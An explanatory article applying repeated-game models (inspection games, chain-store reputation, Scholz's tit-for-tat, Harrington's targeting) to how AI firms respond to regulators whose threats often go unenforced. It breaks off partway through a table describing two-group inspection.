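# Repeated games between AI firms and regulators whose threats are often unenforced

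## How rules, threats and compliance form a repeated game

AI regulation consists of laws and official orders that govern how companies may build, sell and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of these rules carry the threat of a fine or a ban from the market, sometimes after a deadline. Regulators often don't carry out the threat. A deadline may pass without anyone opening a case, an agency may find a violation but accept a promise from the firm, or a new government that favors the product may take office. The firm and its competitors notice, and they remember it when the next rule is introduced.

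Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, treats the dealings between AI firms and regulators as a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same kind of choice many times and can react to what the other did before. Economists have studied polluters, tax evaders and thieves with such tools for decades. They have written far less about AI firms, so much of the reasoning about AI here is by analogy with pollution and tax enforcement.

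### One round of the game

The firm moves first. It can comply, at a cost *c* that includes testing, paperwork and a later release date, or it can violate the rule and save *c*. If it violates the rule and the regulator can prove it, the regulator either punishes the firm or forbears, which means choosing not to sanction a violation that it could sanction.

Suppose *c* is 12 and the fine is 100, both in millions of euros, and the regulator has a 40% chance of detecting and proving a violation. If the regulator punishes every violation it can prove, the expected penalty, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance that the regulator imposes it, is 100 × 0.4 = 40. Since 12 is less than 40, the firm complies.

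In *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 essay, the economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, restated the idea for companies: a firm complies if and only if its cost of compliance is no greater than the expected penalty, which is the inspection probability times the fine. When firms' costs differ, the expected penalty determines how many comply. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 80, half the firms comply when the expected penalty is 40, and a quarter comply when it is 20.

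If the regulator forbears and punishes only a share *q* of the violations it can prove, the expected penalty is 40*q*, which drops below the compliance cost of 12 when *q* drops below 0.3. The regulator could therefore let almost seven in ten proven violations go, and the firm would still do better by complying. So a threat can often go unenforced and still be useful. The regulator has less slack when compliance costs more. With a compliance cost of 30, it has to punish three in four proven violations.

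A regulator could save on inspectors by raising the fine, since a 4% chance of a fine of 1,000 also gives an expected penalty of 40. Becker pointed out that if offenders care only about the average penalty, society loses least by pushing the probability of punishment towards zero and raising the punishment to match, because catching people costs money. In practice, fines usually can't rise that far. Heyes lists statutory maximums, the firm's wealth and politics as limits, and on the last quotes the economist Winston Harrington's remark that "severe but rarely used penalties might seem capricious and unfair". A large corporation can also move its riskiest activities into a subsidiary with few assets, which lowers the maximum a regulator can collect.

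### Threats that the regulator would rather not carry out

So far, we have assumed that the regulator is willing to punish. To explain that willingness, we now give the regulator payoffs too. Suppose the harm from a violation lowers the regulator's payoff by 20, and punishing the violation lowers it by another 15 because of lawyers, staff time and political trouble. The fine goes to the treasury, so the regulator gains nothing from it. For simplicity, suppose the regulator already has proof of the violation.

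| What happens | Firm's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The firm complies | −12 | 0 |
| The firm violates and the regulator forbears | 0 | −20 |
| The firm violates and the regulator punishes | −100 | −35 |

We can solve a game like this by working backwards from the last move. Once the firm has broken the rule, the harm of 20 is done. The regulator then forbears, because its payoff is −20 if it forbears and −35 if it enforces. The firm can predict this, so it violates the rule for a payoff of 0 rather than complying for −12. The fine of 100 has no effect because the regulator won't impose it, and raising it to 1,000 would not change that.

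A second way to play the game looks stable at first. The regulator vows to punish every violation, and the firm believes it and complies, so the vow is never tested. This is a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome, because neither side would gain by changing its plan alone. But it depends on a vow that the regulator would break if the firm did violate the rules. According to Econlib's biography of the German economist Reinhard Selten, he introduced "subgame perfection" in 1965 to rule out economically unreasonable equilibria. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Selten and his co-winners cites equilibria that depend on threats or promises as the kind of problem his work addressed. A threat is credible if the party making it would find it worth carrying out when the time came. Here, the regulator's threat is credible only if punishing brings it more than 15 in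 later rounds, so it cannot be credible in a one-round game.

### The inspection game, and why a bigger fine may not help

In the game above, the regulator reacts to a violation it already knows about. Often, though, it has to decide whether to inspect before it knows whether the firm has broken the rules. Inspection games model this situation. The firm chooses whether to break the rules and the regulator chooses whether to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice first.

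In this example, the firm still saves 12 by violating and pays a fine of 100 if caught. An inspection costs the regulator 5 and always uncovers a violation, and catching a violator is worth 10 to the regulator. No fixed pair of choices lasts. If the regulator always inspects, the firm complies, so the regulator gains by stopping, but then the firm violates and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. In the only stable outcome, both sides choose at random, each at the rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain from switching. The firm is indifferent when the chance of inspection times 100 equals 12, so the regulator inspects 12% of the time. The regulator is indifferent when the chance of a violation times 10 equals 5, so the firm violates half the time.

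If the fine doubles to 200, the inspection rate falls to 6%, but the violation rate stays at 50% because the fine doesn't enter the regulator's calculation. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989) that, in equilibrium, the size of the penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people break it. He called the opposite assumption the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" because it treats a rational opponent like the weather. Becker's model takes the chance of getting caught as given, whereas in the inspection game the regulator chooses it and inspects less when the fine goes up.

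If Tsebelis is right, a government that wants fewer violations should change its own agency's payoffs. In the example, cutting the cost of an inspection from 5 to 2 reduces violations from 50% to 20%, which no increase in the fine can do.

People in laboratories only partly behave as the game predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 participants in Leipzig play a version of the game for 30 rounds, with thefts from other players standing in for crime. In equilibrium, the theft rate would be 50% under both low and high punishment, and the inspection rate would fall from 83% to 20% when punishment rose. Higher punishment did reduce inspections, though less than predicted. It also reduced thefts, and the estimated effect on thefts was stronger than the effect on inspections. Rauhut and Junker's explanation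 is that players did not reason well enough to reach the equilibrium. A large company with a legal department may calculate better than a volunteer, so it is hard to know whether AI firms would act more like the prediction or the participants.

In a newer experiment, *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) gave some of its 675 participants the chance to take money meant for the German Red Cross, while others set the odds of catching them at anywhere from 25% to 85%. When a person rather than a random draw had chosen the sanction, enforcers set higher odds of detection alongside higher sanctions instead of relaxing enforcement. The potential takers did not anticipate this, and their guesses about detection were about the same whether the sanction was small or large. Participants played only once and so had no record to learn from, but the finding suggests that a larger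 headline fine may not by itself convince firms that somebody is watching.

### Why regulators of AI firms often forbear

Some reasons for forbearance raise the cost of punishing, the 15 in the example, and others lower the 40% chance of proof.

The probability of a sanction depends on the public resources spent finding violators and proving them liable, as Polinsky and Shavell (2005) write in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, so a small staff makes sanctions less likely. A fixed staff is also spread more thinly as more firms break the rule. In *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions*, Tabarrok (1997) models how crime strains police and courts, which lowers each offender's chance of punishment. Suppose there are four AI firms and an agency that can pursue only one case. A lone violator faces a 40% chance of a sanction and an expected penalty of 40, so no firm wants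 to violate first. If all four violate, each faces a chance of about 10% and an expected penalty of 10, and violating pays for everyone. Universal compliance and universal violation are both stable, and which one a regulator ends up with may depend on little more than how things started.

Violations are hard to prove even in older and simpler industries. Heyes points out that "compliant" is usually the default label in official statistics, so it means only that the agency has not shown otherwise. In 1979 the US General Accounting Office estimated that just 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Firms can also spend money to make themselves harder to inspect, a possibility Heyes modelled. AI firms start with an advantage here because most of the evidence about how they trained and tested a model is on their own computers. Punishments are also often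 challenged in court. Heyes cites William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, as saying that four out of every five of his decisions ended up there. Each lawsuit makes punishment more expensive for the regulator and may reduce the fine the firm pays.

A product's popularity can also make a threat harder to carry out, because banning a chatbot that millions of people use at work punishes voters as well as the company. Ministers courting investment, or foreign governments protecting their own companies, can press an agency to drop a case.

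Firms can also threaten to leave a market. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that the company might pull out of the European Union if it could not comply with the coming AI Act, but he took it back within days. A threat to leave is credible only if the firm would do better by leaving than by complying. If a market is worth 60 to the firm and compliance costs 12, the threat is a bluff. In a small country where the market is worth 8 and compliance costs the same, the firm would do better to leave, so the regulator has good reason to be lenient.

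Regulators' leniency can be a sensible choice rather than a sign of weakness, since a warning that gets a problem fixed is cheaper than a lawsuit. The enforcement pyramid, a series of responses that starts with persuasion and ends with fines and bans, is designed to allow this leniency.

### Unenforced, unenforceable and symbolic measures

A rule that has never had any practical effect may be unenforced, unenforceable or symbolic. A measure is unenforced when the regulator has the power to act but chooses not to, as with the US ban on TikTok. It is unenforceable when the regulator lacks the legal, technical or political means to carry it out, as with the €20 million fine that France imposed in 2022 on Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with no establishment in the EU. It is symbolic when it is adopted mainly for what it signals, whether or not anyone intends to enforce it,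 like the nuclear-free zones declared in the 1980s by American towns that had no weapons plants.

Unenforced, unenforceable and symbolic rules can look identical from outside for years, since none of them leads to fines. A careful firm should still treat them differently. A new minister or president can start enforcing an unenforced rule. If the firm puts the chance of that at 10%, the expected penalty in the running example is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4, and the firm violates the rule. Raising the fine to 300 brings the expected penalty back to 12, just enough to make the firm hesitate, although no regulator has ever punished anybody. An unenforceable rule has no such effect until the regulator gains the means to enforce it. With a symbolic rule, the firm has to guess whether somebody might one day try to enforce it.

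### What repetition adds

One early objection to Tsebelis's argument was that the game has more than one round. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), a published exchange over the argument, William Bianco held that an iterated game was the right model. This seems clearly correct for regulation, because the same handful of AI companies release new systems every few months under the same few agencies.

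Repetition can make a threat credible because punishing a firm now can change how it behaves later. Suppose that punishing today lowers the regulator's payoff by 15 but makes the firm comply in every later round, which raises the regulator's payoff by 20 each time. The present value of those gains depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next round compared with this one. The gains add up to 20δ + 20δ² + 20δ³ + …, or 20δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.8 the total is 80, which is above 15, so the threat is credible. At δ = 0.3 it is under 9, so the regulator forbears. The threshold is about 0.43, and an agency head who expects to be gone in a year may well have a δ below it. If punishment makes the firm comply for only one round, δ has to exceed 0.75.

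A firm's patience also matters, because penalties arrive late. Investigations and appeals might delay the expected penalty of 40 by four rounds. A firm with a discount factor of 0.8 values that penalty at about 16 today and complies, while a firm with a factor of 0.7 values it at less than 10 and breaks the rule. Companies racing to release the next model are probably among the less patient, so slow enforcement would deter them less than the size of the fine suggests.

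A regulator that punishes a firm to secure its future compliance will not do so in the last round if both sides know which round that is. Punishing in the second-to-last round then can't change what the firm expects in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. AI regulation has no fixed last round, but a government's term in office does.

The sum also holds only if punishment changes what the firm expects. A regulator's regulatory reputation is what firms believe, from past rounds, about how likely it is to punish. In the example, it is the firm's running estimate of *q*. Other companies watch the same cases and revise their own estimates, so one sanction can deter several firms, while letting one firm off can weaken deterrence for the others too.

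There are four main views on how a long period without enforcement affects compliance. The most familiar is that each unpunished violation lowers the firm's estimate of *q*, and that the threat stops working once the estimate falls below the critical 30%. Others hold that a threat can be enough even if the regulator rarely carries it out. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) start from the observation that many firms comply although audits are rare and penalties low, and test a model in which a firm's record determines how closely the regulator watches it. A more optimistic view is that rules work without enforcement because customers, investors, courts and a firm's own staff come to treat the rule as normal behavior, so the firm loses something by breaking it even if the regulator does nothing. The most pessimistic view is that weak enforcement is worse than no rule, since honest firms pay the 12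 while their rivals keep it, and the public believes it has a protection that it does not have.

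## The view that a threat not carried out stops working

A firm cannot see a regulator's intentions, so it has to judge them from the regulator's record. On this view, each violation that goes unpunished is evidence that the next one will go unpunished too. The firm may therefore stop complying even though the law and the fine haven't changed.

Research on individuals gives the view some support. The social psychologist Tyler (2024) concludes from a large literature on sanctions that deterrence often works, and that its effect depends mostly on how likely people think punishment is. He adds that deterrence is a costly way to increase compliance slightly. Companies may respond differently, but the theory behind the view has concerned companies from the start, because it grew out of a puzzle about shops.

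### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 Selten described a chain store with a branch in each of 20 towns. Each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) gives Selten's payoffs for each town. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 and the competitor earns 1. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0.

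A few early price wars look like a sensible investment for the chain. If the first seven competitors enter and meet a price war, and the next nine stay out, the chain has earned 9 × 5 = 45 with four towns still to go. That is more than the 40 it would earn by sharing the market in all 20.

Yet the chain can't deter competitors if everyone reasons perfectly. As in any game with a known last round, the reasoning starts at the end. The chain has nobody left to scare in town 20, so it shares the market there. It then has no reason to fight in town 19 or in any earlier town, so every competitor enters. Selten did not believe that real competitors would still enter after watching several price wars, and he called the mismatch a paradox.

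When the game is applied to regulation, the regulator takes the chain's place and each firm takes a competitor's place. Entering the market corresponds to violating the rule, and a price war corresponds to a punishment. If the regulator has a known last round, it never punishes and every firm violates. Threats never deter firms in this game, so failing to carry one out cannot make it less effective. The firms already know everything about the regulator, so they learn nothing from its actions. The view that a threat not carried out stops working therefore requires firms to be unsure what kind of regulator they face.

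### Tough and soft regulators

Two papers in the same 1982 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* introduced that doubt. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) let the competitors suspect that the chain might be "strong", meaning that it would gain from a price war even in a single town. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) let them suspect that the chain follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. Milgrom and Roberts traced the paradox to common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows sharing is the chain's best reply, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If this is even slightly in doubt, the chain's past behavior helps predict its future behavior.

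For regulation, we can call the two types tough and soft. A tough regulator always punishes a violation it can prove, perhaps because its head built a career on enforcement, while a soft regulator never does. As before, compliance costs 12, the fine is 100 and the regulator has a 40% chance of proving a violation. Firms initially think the regulator is equally likely to be tough or soft, so the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. This is more than the cost of compliance, so a firm complies.

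Now suppose that another firm has an old product that would cost 25 to bring into line. It violates the rule. The whole industry knows about the violation, but nobody outside the agency knows whether the agency could prove it, and no fine follows. A soft regulator was certain to do nothing, while a tough one had a 60% chance of doing nothing for lack of proof. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new belief that the regulator is tough:

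(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375

Each further violation that passes without a fine lowers the belief in the same way.

| Known violations left unpunished | Belief that the regulator is tough | Expected penalty | What a firm with a cost of 12 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 | Complies |
| 1 | 37.5% | 15 | Complies |
| 2 | 26.5% | 10.6 | Violates |
| 3 | 18% | 7.1 | Violates |

The 30% threshold from the previous section applies to this belief, so compliance ends after the second unpunished violation. The regulator may still be tough, since a tough regulator has a 36% chance of failing to prove either case.

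The decline is gradual because the firms are unsure whether the agency has proof. If the agency announced that it had proved the first violation and then imposed no sanction, the firms' belief that it is tough would fall from 50% to zero at once, because a tough regulator would never do that. In this model, publishing a finding without a sanction damages the agency's credibility more than saying nothing.

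A tough regulator can also regain credibility. Once firms start violating the rule, each violation gives the regulator a 40% chance of a provable case, so the chance that four violations all go unpunished is only 13%. A single fine makes firms certain that the regulator is tough, because a soft regulator never punishes. If nobody violates the rule, firms learn nothing from the absence of fines, so a regulator can go years without a case and keep its credibility. The view is about violations that firms know of, so a short record of fines is not enough to show that it applies.

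### Why a soft regulator may punish early

The analysis so far has assumed that the soft regulator is naive, but one that understands how firms learn might punish some violations to look tough.

In the previous section, punishing lowered the regulator's payoff by 15 and each avoided violation was worth 20. For simplicity, suppose proof is now certain and public. A firm then complies if it sees at least a 12% chance of punishment. The regulator's discount factor is 0.6, and firms still start with a 50% belief that it is tough.

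- In the last round, a soft regulator forbears because it has nobody left to impress.
- With one more round to come, punishing now would prevent one violation, worth 20 × 0.6 = 12 today. That is less than 15, so it forbears.
- With two more rounds to come, punishing is worth 12 + 7.2 = 19.2, so it punishes.

A soft regulator would punish violations in every early round, because it then has the most to gain from a reputation for toughness. Firms can work this out, so they comply from the beginning and the regulator seldom has to carry out a threat. Near the end, it would let a violation go, as a government might in its last months.

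Applying Kreps and Wilson's formula to these payoffs gives the same patience threshold as in the previous section. A soft regulator less patient than this does not punish even the first violation. Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is worth more when the game lasts longer and future payoffs matter more.

Even a very small chance that the regulator is tough can be enough to make firms comply. In one of Kreps and Wilson's examples, a firm gains from violating only if the chance of punishment is below one half, and firms initially think there is a 10% chance that the regulator is tough. With five or more rounds left, a soft regulator would punish any violation, so firms comply. With three rounds left, the firm violates and a soft regulator punishes it one time in three. If the regulator punishes, firms' estimate of the chance that it is tough rises from 10% to 25%, and the next firm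 is indifferent between violating and complying. If it doesn't punish, that estimate drops to zero and every later firm violates. When the initial chance of toughness is only one in a thousand, firms still comply as long as more than ten rounds remain.

This is the most extreme form of the view, because a regulator that gives way once loses its whole reputation. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, punishing a firm later convinces no one. A single fine restored the regulator's reputation completely in the earlier table, but only because soft regulators there never bluffed. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that other assumptions about what firms believe after such a surprise would also work, so how easily a regulator can repair its reputation depends partly on the modeller's assumptions. They also found that the result in this model is the same whether the chain store faces many competitors once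 each or one competitor many times, so it carries over to the small group of companies that AI regulators deal with.

Firms may also build reputations. Kreps and Wilson consider competitors who might be strong, meaning that they would enter even if they were certain of a price war. A weak competitor may then keep entering and losing money in the hope that the chain gives up. In the resulting game of chicken, a bluffing player on either side usually holds out for another round but occasionally gives in. An AI company could similarly appeal every fine and keep the disputed product on sale to convince the regulator that fines will never change its behavior. A regulator that believes this gains nothing by punishing the company, and may hold back even though it would have punished any other firm.

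### When firms see only part of what the regulator does

In the 1982 models, firms learn about the regulator only from its decisions. In practice they also read about its budget, its staff departures and its minister's speeches. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds news of this kind to the chain-store game, as a public signal about the incumbent's type in every round. The news gradually exposes a soft incumbent whatever it does, so a soft incumbent gains less by fighting to look tough. If the news is weak, long games still produce the full deterrence that Kreps and Wilson found. If the news is informative enough and fighting is costly enough, full deterrence fails, even for an incumbent that values future profits almost as much as current ones. A soft agency whose troubles are widely reported may therefore gain little from one high-profile fine.

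Firms also often can't tell what the regulator did. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies a long-lived player whose opponents see only noisy signals of its actions. The opponents think the player may be committed to one course of action, but it is actually a "normal" player that maximizes its own payoff. If a normal player would not want to keep to that course in a single round, the opponents eventually learn, with probability one, that the player is normal, so its reputation for commitment can't last forever.

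This happens because each small lapse barely damages the regulator's reputation. Suppose firms are 95% sure that a soft regulator is tough. If it lets one violation go and firms cannot tell whether it had proof, their belief falls only to about 92% under the same updating rule as before. Hardly any firm changes its behavior, the regulator saves 15, and it faces the same temptation next time. After eight such cases, the belief is down to 24%, and a firm with a compliance cost of 12 violates. If firms could see everything, the first lapse would end the regulator's reputation, so a patient soft regulator would avoid it.

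This result probably describes AI regulation better than the 1982 models do, because competitors can seldom tell whether an agency chose not to act or just had no case. However, the theorem covers only the long run and doesn't predict when a reputation will fade, so a regulator's might last for three cases or thirty. Cripps and colleagues stress that a patient player can benefit greatly from its reputation in the early rounds.

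The outcome also depends on how much firms remember. In some models where opponents recall only the most recent actions, a player repeatedly runs its reputation down and then rebuilds it. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) finds that these cycles are not inevitable and depend on whether the two sides' actions reinforce or replace each other. A company whose lawyers keep files on every past case is unlikely to forget much, though a change of management could cause it to forget more.

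### How long a punishment keeps working

If unpunished violations wear down a regulator's reputation, how long compliance lasts after a punishment also matters. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman studied this for police crackdowns, which are sudden increases in police presence or sanctions. His 1990 review of 18 case studies found apparent initial deterrence in 15. The effect usually began to fade after a short time, sometimes while the police were still there. In five cases, though, offending stayed lower after the crackdown ended, which Sherman called residual deterrence.

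One of his cases was a six-month crackdown on parking violations and street crime in the Georgetown area of Washington. Arrests and fines rose a lot and crime fell modestly. At least a month after the crackdown ended, residents still believed that offenders were more likely to be caught.

*Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) explains this pattern with a version of the inspection game in which starting to inspect costs extra. Its example is the US Federal Trade Commission, which had to pay for a forensics laboratory, new experts and equipment when it decided to pursue large companies over privacy in the late 2000s. An agency that started inspecting AI models would face similar costs.

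In the model, the public sees only convictions. After a conviction, firms know that the regulator was inspecting in that round. They reason that it may well continue, because stopping would mean paying the start-up cost again later, so few of them offend. As rounds pass without another conviction, firms become less confident that the regulator is still inspecting. Offending rises to its usual level and stays there until the next conviction restarts the cycle. Because firms can't see whether the regulator is inspecting, they keep complying for a while even if it stopped right after the conviction.

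How quickly the threat weakens depends on how many firms are breaking the rule. Suppose inspectors catch every offender, and firms think there is an 80% chance that inspectors are still at work. A round without a conviction lowers that estimate to 78% if the chance of an offence in the round was 10%, and to 71% if it was 40%. Compliance therefore protects the regulator's reputation at first, because firms expect no convictions when nearly everyone complies. As more firms offend, a lack of convictions becomes stronger evidence that nobody is inspecting.

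In the inspection game from the previous section, with an inspection cost of 2 and a catch worth 10, firms violated 20% of the time. If we add a start-up cost of 5 and set the discount factor at 0.9, Dilmé and Garrett's formula gives a violation rate of 45% once the effect of the last conviction has worn off. Higher start-up costs also lengthen the period of good behavior after a conviction. An agency that seldom starts inspecting may therefore see long periods of good behavior after each fine and still face more violations between them.

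Dilmé and Garrett also found that publishing every inspection decision makes things worse when the regulator and firms interact often, because firms offend more when they know the regulator has stopped inspecting. This counts against making AI regulators fully open about their work, but the result may not hold when inspections are rare.

In their baseline model, the regulator wants convictions. When they assumed instead that it cares only about preventing offences, they found the same kind of cycles, but also an outcome in which all firms offend and the regulator never inspects. In that outcome, firms would treat a conviction as a one-off, so the regulator would gain nothing from it. This is the most worrying possibility for a regulator that has already lost its credibility, because punishment would deter firms only if they were willing to change their minds, and even then it could take several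 punishments in a row.

Dilmé and Garrett assume that firms reason correctly, but people may simply overreact to recent news. They discuss a study of the British army in the First World War, where executions of deserters modestly reduced desertion even though a recent execution did not make the next deserter more likely to be executed. Under either explanation the effect of a fine wears off, which is the point that matters most for this view. The explanations differ on whether the regulator has to keep up real inspections between fines.

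### Mercy and new officials

One objection is that firms may see forbearance as mercy. A regulator might let a company off because the violation was minor or the company fixed it quickly, and competitors might understand that this was the reason.

In Kreps and Wilson's model, a regulator can let a violation go without harming its reputation if a strong regulator would have done the same. Kreps and Wilson describe a two-round example in which both the strong and the weak type of regulator let the first violation go. The second firm learns nothing from this, because both types behaved the same way, and it complies. They rejected this outcome as not very sensible, since it works only if firms would have taken a punishment as a sign of weakness, but the general point still holds.

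Forgiving some violations slows a regulator's loss of reputation, but it removes most of the reputation's value as a deterrent. Suppose that firms expect a tough regulator to forgive, at random, half of the violations it can prove. Their belief that the regulator is tough then falls more slowly, from 50% to 44%, 39% and 34% over three unpunished violations. But the expected penalty from a tough regulator halves from 40 to 20, so a firm that thinks there is a 50% chance that the regulator is tough expects a penalty of only 10 and violates from the first round.

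Mercy works much better when it has clear limits. If a tough regulator forgives only accidental violations that the firm reports itself, a firm planning a deliberate violation still faces the full 40, and the forgiven cases give competitors no reason to doubt that the regulator is tough. The objection succeeds if outsiders can tell which cases qualify, which is very hard when agencies settle confidentially or give no reasons.

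Announcing leniency beforehand may also help. *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) studies a seller who tells customers what it intends to do, and whose later customers see only whether it kept its word. By analogy, a regulator that announces a one-year grace period and then ignores violations for that year has kept its word, while a regulator that promises fines from August and imposes none has broken it, even though firms pay no fines in either case.

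Another objection is that firms may face a different official next time. If toughness depends on who is in charge, the last commissioner's record is a poor guide to how the next one will act. Cripps and colleagues themselves suggest that lasting reputations require a process that keeps renewing uncertainty about a player's type, and they cite models in which the type changes over time.

Suppose that in the belief example there is a 20% chance after each round that a new official takes over, whom firms again consider 50% likely to be tough. After one, two and three unpunished violations, firms' belief that the official is tough is 40%, 33% and 28%, so compliance ends after the third violation, whereas without turnover it ended after the second. The belief never falls below about 21%. If the chance of a new official is 40% per round, it never falls below about 34%, and a firm with a compliance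 cost of 12 goes on complying indefinitely. Frequent turnover can therefore keep a threat working even if nobody carries it out. But it also erodes the reputation of an official who did punish, and it shortens the horizon that gave a soft official a reason to punish.

How much turnover helps depends on why firms think the regulator did not carry out its threats. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), firms are unsure whether the inspector has the capacity to audit often enough to deter them, and they take a lack of audits as a sign that it does not. Once they doubt its capacity enough, their behavior is settled for a long time, and the inspector has to work against that. A new commissioner with the same few investigators and the same crowded courts would inherit this doubt. A firm that blames the last commissioner's politics has reason to start again from 50%, and for a company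 with products in many countries, the cheapest way to find out whether the new commissioner will enforce a rule may be to break it once.

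## The view that a rarely used threat can keep firms compliant

The models in the previous section depend on firms' doubts about the regulator. Suppose instead that firms know how the regulator works, and that it treats each firm according to that firm's past behavior. The regulator can then get firms to comply while imposing very few sanctions, because a firm that breaks the rules loses its lenient treatment. Two models from the 1980s, both about pollution, support this view.

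### A firm and a pollution agency

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz 1984) describes a firm and an agency that deal with each other year after year. The firm wants low costs and the agency wants less pollution. Each year the firm either complies or tries to evade the rules. The agency can be flexible, overlooking trivial breaches and accepting a cheaper method that does the same job, or it can enforce every rule to the letter. Neither side knows the other's choice until the year is over.

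| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2m, pollution falls by 100 tons | Firm pays $4m, pollution falls by 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1m, pollution falls by 50 tons | Firm pays $3m, pollution falls by 75 tons |

Scholz based the top-left and bottom-right cells on two California cases, using rough figures. In one district, the firm and the agency agreed on production changes that cut hydrocarbon emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, at much lower cost. In another district, the two sides went to court over a similar rule. The litigation delayed the firm's modernization for several years, and the firm then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as inefficiently as it could.

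The other two cells are hypothetical. If the firm misleads a flexible agency about how much pollution it has cut, it pays only $1m, and the agency unknowingly settles for 50 tons. If the firm develops a new method and the agency then insists on the scrubber, the firm pays for both. Scholz writes that the firm and the agency in the friendlier district worried a lot about these outcomes. The firm sent formal letters about its progress, but the agency would discuss them only by phone and unofficially.

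If the two sides met only once, the firm would save $1m by evading, whether or not the agency was strict, and the agency would gain 25 tons by being strict, whether or not the firm evaded. They would end up in court, although both would prefer the top-left cell. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Repeating the game can let the agency and the firm cooperate. Suppose the agency plays tit for tat, a strategy that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had found to do well in computer tournaments. The agency starts out flexible, and then each year it is strict with firms that evaded the year before and flexible with the rest. A firm that evades once saves $1m this year but pays $4m instead of $2m next year, when it returns to compliance. The firm therefore gains from evading only if $1m today is worth more than $2m next year, so it complies if its discount factor is above one half. Scholz shows that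 the same threshold applies to a firm that evades every year and to one that evades every other year.

The same is true of the agency if the firm also plays tit for tat. If the agency is strict with a compliant firm, it gains 25 tons this year, but the firm evades next year and the agency gets 50 tons instead of 100. So the agency stays flexible if its own discount factor is above one half.

Scholz put a typical firm's discount factor at about 0.8, based on the cost of capital of an average industrial corporation. At that value, complying forever costs the firm $10m in present value, compared with $11.7m for evading every other year and $13m for evading every year. When firms comply for this reason, the agency never punishes anybody, so the number of sanctions would be a very poor measure of its strength.

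### Why the agency must both punish and forgive

Scholz describes the right strategy as both vengeful and forgiving. If the agency stayed flexible after an evasion, the firm would evade every year and pay $1m each time. Inspectors at the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, told researchers that some firms had exploited relaxed inspections in this way.

Forgiveness is also necessary, though less obviously. If the agency permanently blacklists any firm it catches, the firm pays $3m a year to evade and $4m to comply, so it evades forever and the agency gets 75 tons a year instead of 100. Under tit for tat, the same firm can return to compliance by paying $4m for one year and $2m a year after that. With a discount factor of 0.8, this costs $12m in total, while continuing to evade costs $15m.

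The agency does not have to retaliate every time. If it responds to an evasion with probability *q* and otherwise stays flexible, the firm's extra cost next year falls from $2m to an average of 2*q* million. The firm complies if 2*q* × 0.8 is more than 1, so *q* still has to be at least 63%. The threat is rarely used in this model because few firms evade, and evasion would soon become much more common if the agency ignored most of it.

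Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War, had a similar view of business. According to Scholz, Bowles thought that about 20% of firms would comply with any rule, about 5% would never comply, and the other 75% would comply if they believed that the government would punish the 5%. On these figures, convincing action against the 5% keeps compliance at 95%, and without it compliance drops to 20%. Bowles didn't measure these shares, but his impression explains why a handful of cases could matter so much.

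Scholz's later examples show how easily cooperation can fail. In one, the firm's costs lie between $9,000 and $10,000, and it cooperates if its discount factor is above 0.67. If flexible treatment saves the firm 10% of its costs, the threshold falls to 0.23. If the agency instead gets slightly more out of cooperative firms, so that cooperating costs $9,550 rather than $9,400, the threshold rises to 0.92 and a typical firm evades. Fines encourage cooperation only if cooperative firms expect smaller ones than evasive firms do, because adding the same amount to every firm's fine doesn't change the threshold.

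Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite later used Scholz's game as a foundation for their enforcement pyramid.

### Harrington's paradox

In Scholz's model, the agency can see by the end of the year what each firm did. Most real agencies can't, and many can't impose large fines either. In 1988 Winston Harrington pointed out that American firms seemed to comply with pollution rules most of the time anyway. According to his figures for Connecticut, which Heyes reports, the state knew of 800 violations in an average year and penalized 21 of them, with an average penalty of $221. The expected penalty for a known violation was therefore about $6.

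Harrington's explanation is that agencies sort firms by their record. Friesen (2001) describes the model with two groups of firms in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. Inspectors seldom visit firms in the first group and don't fine the violators they find there, but they move them to the second group, where they inspect more often and impose fines. A firm can return to the first group only if an inspection shows that it is complying, and even then it may have to wait.

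| | Lightly watched group | Closely watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection in each round | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation that inspectors find | 0 | 100 |
| How a firm leaves the group | Inspectors find a violation | Inspectors find compliance, and then the firm has a 50% chance of leaving |

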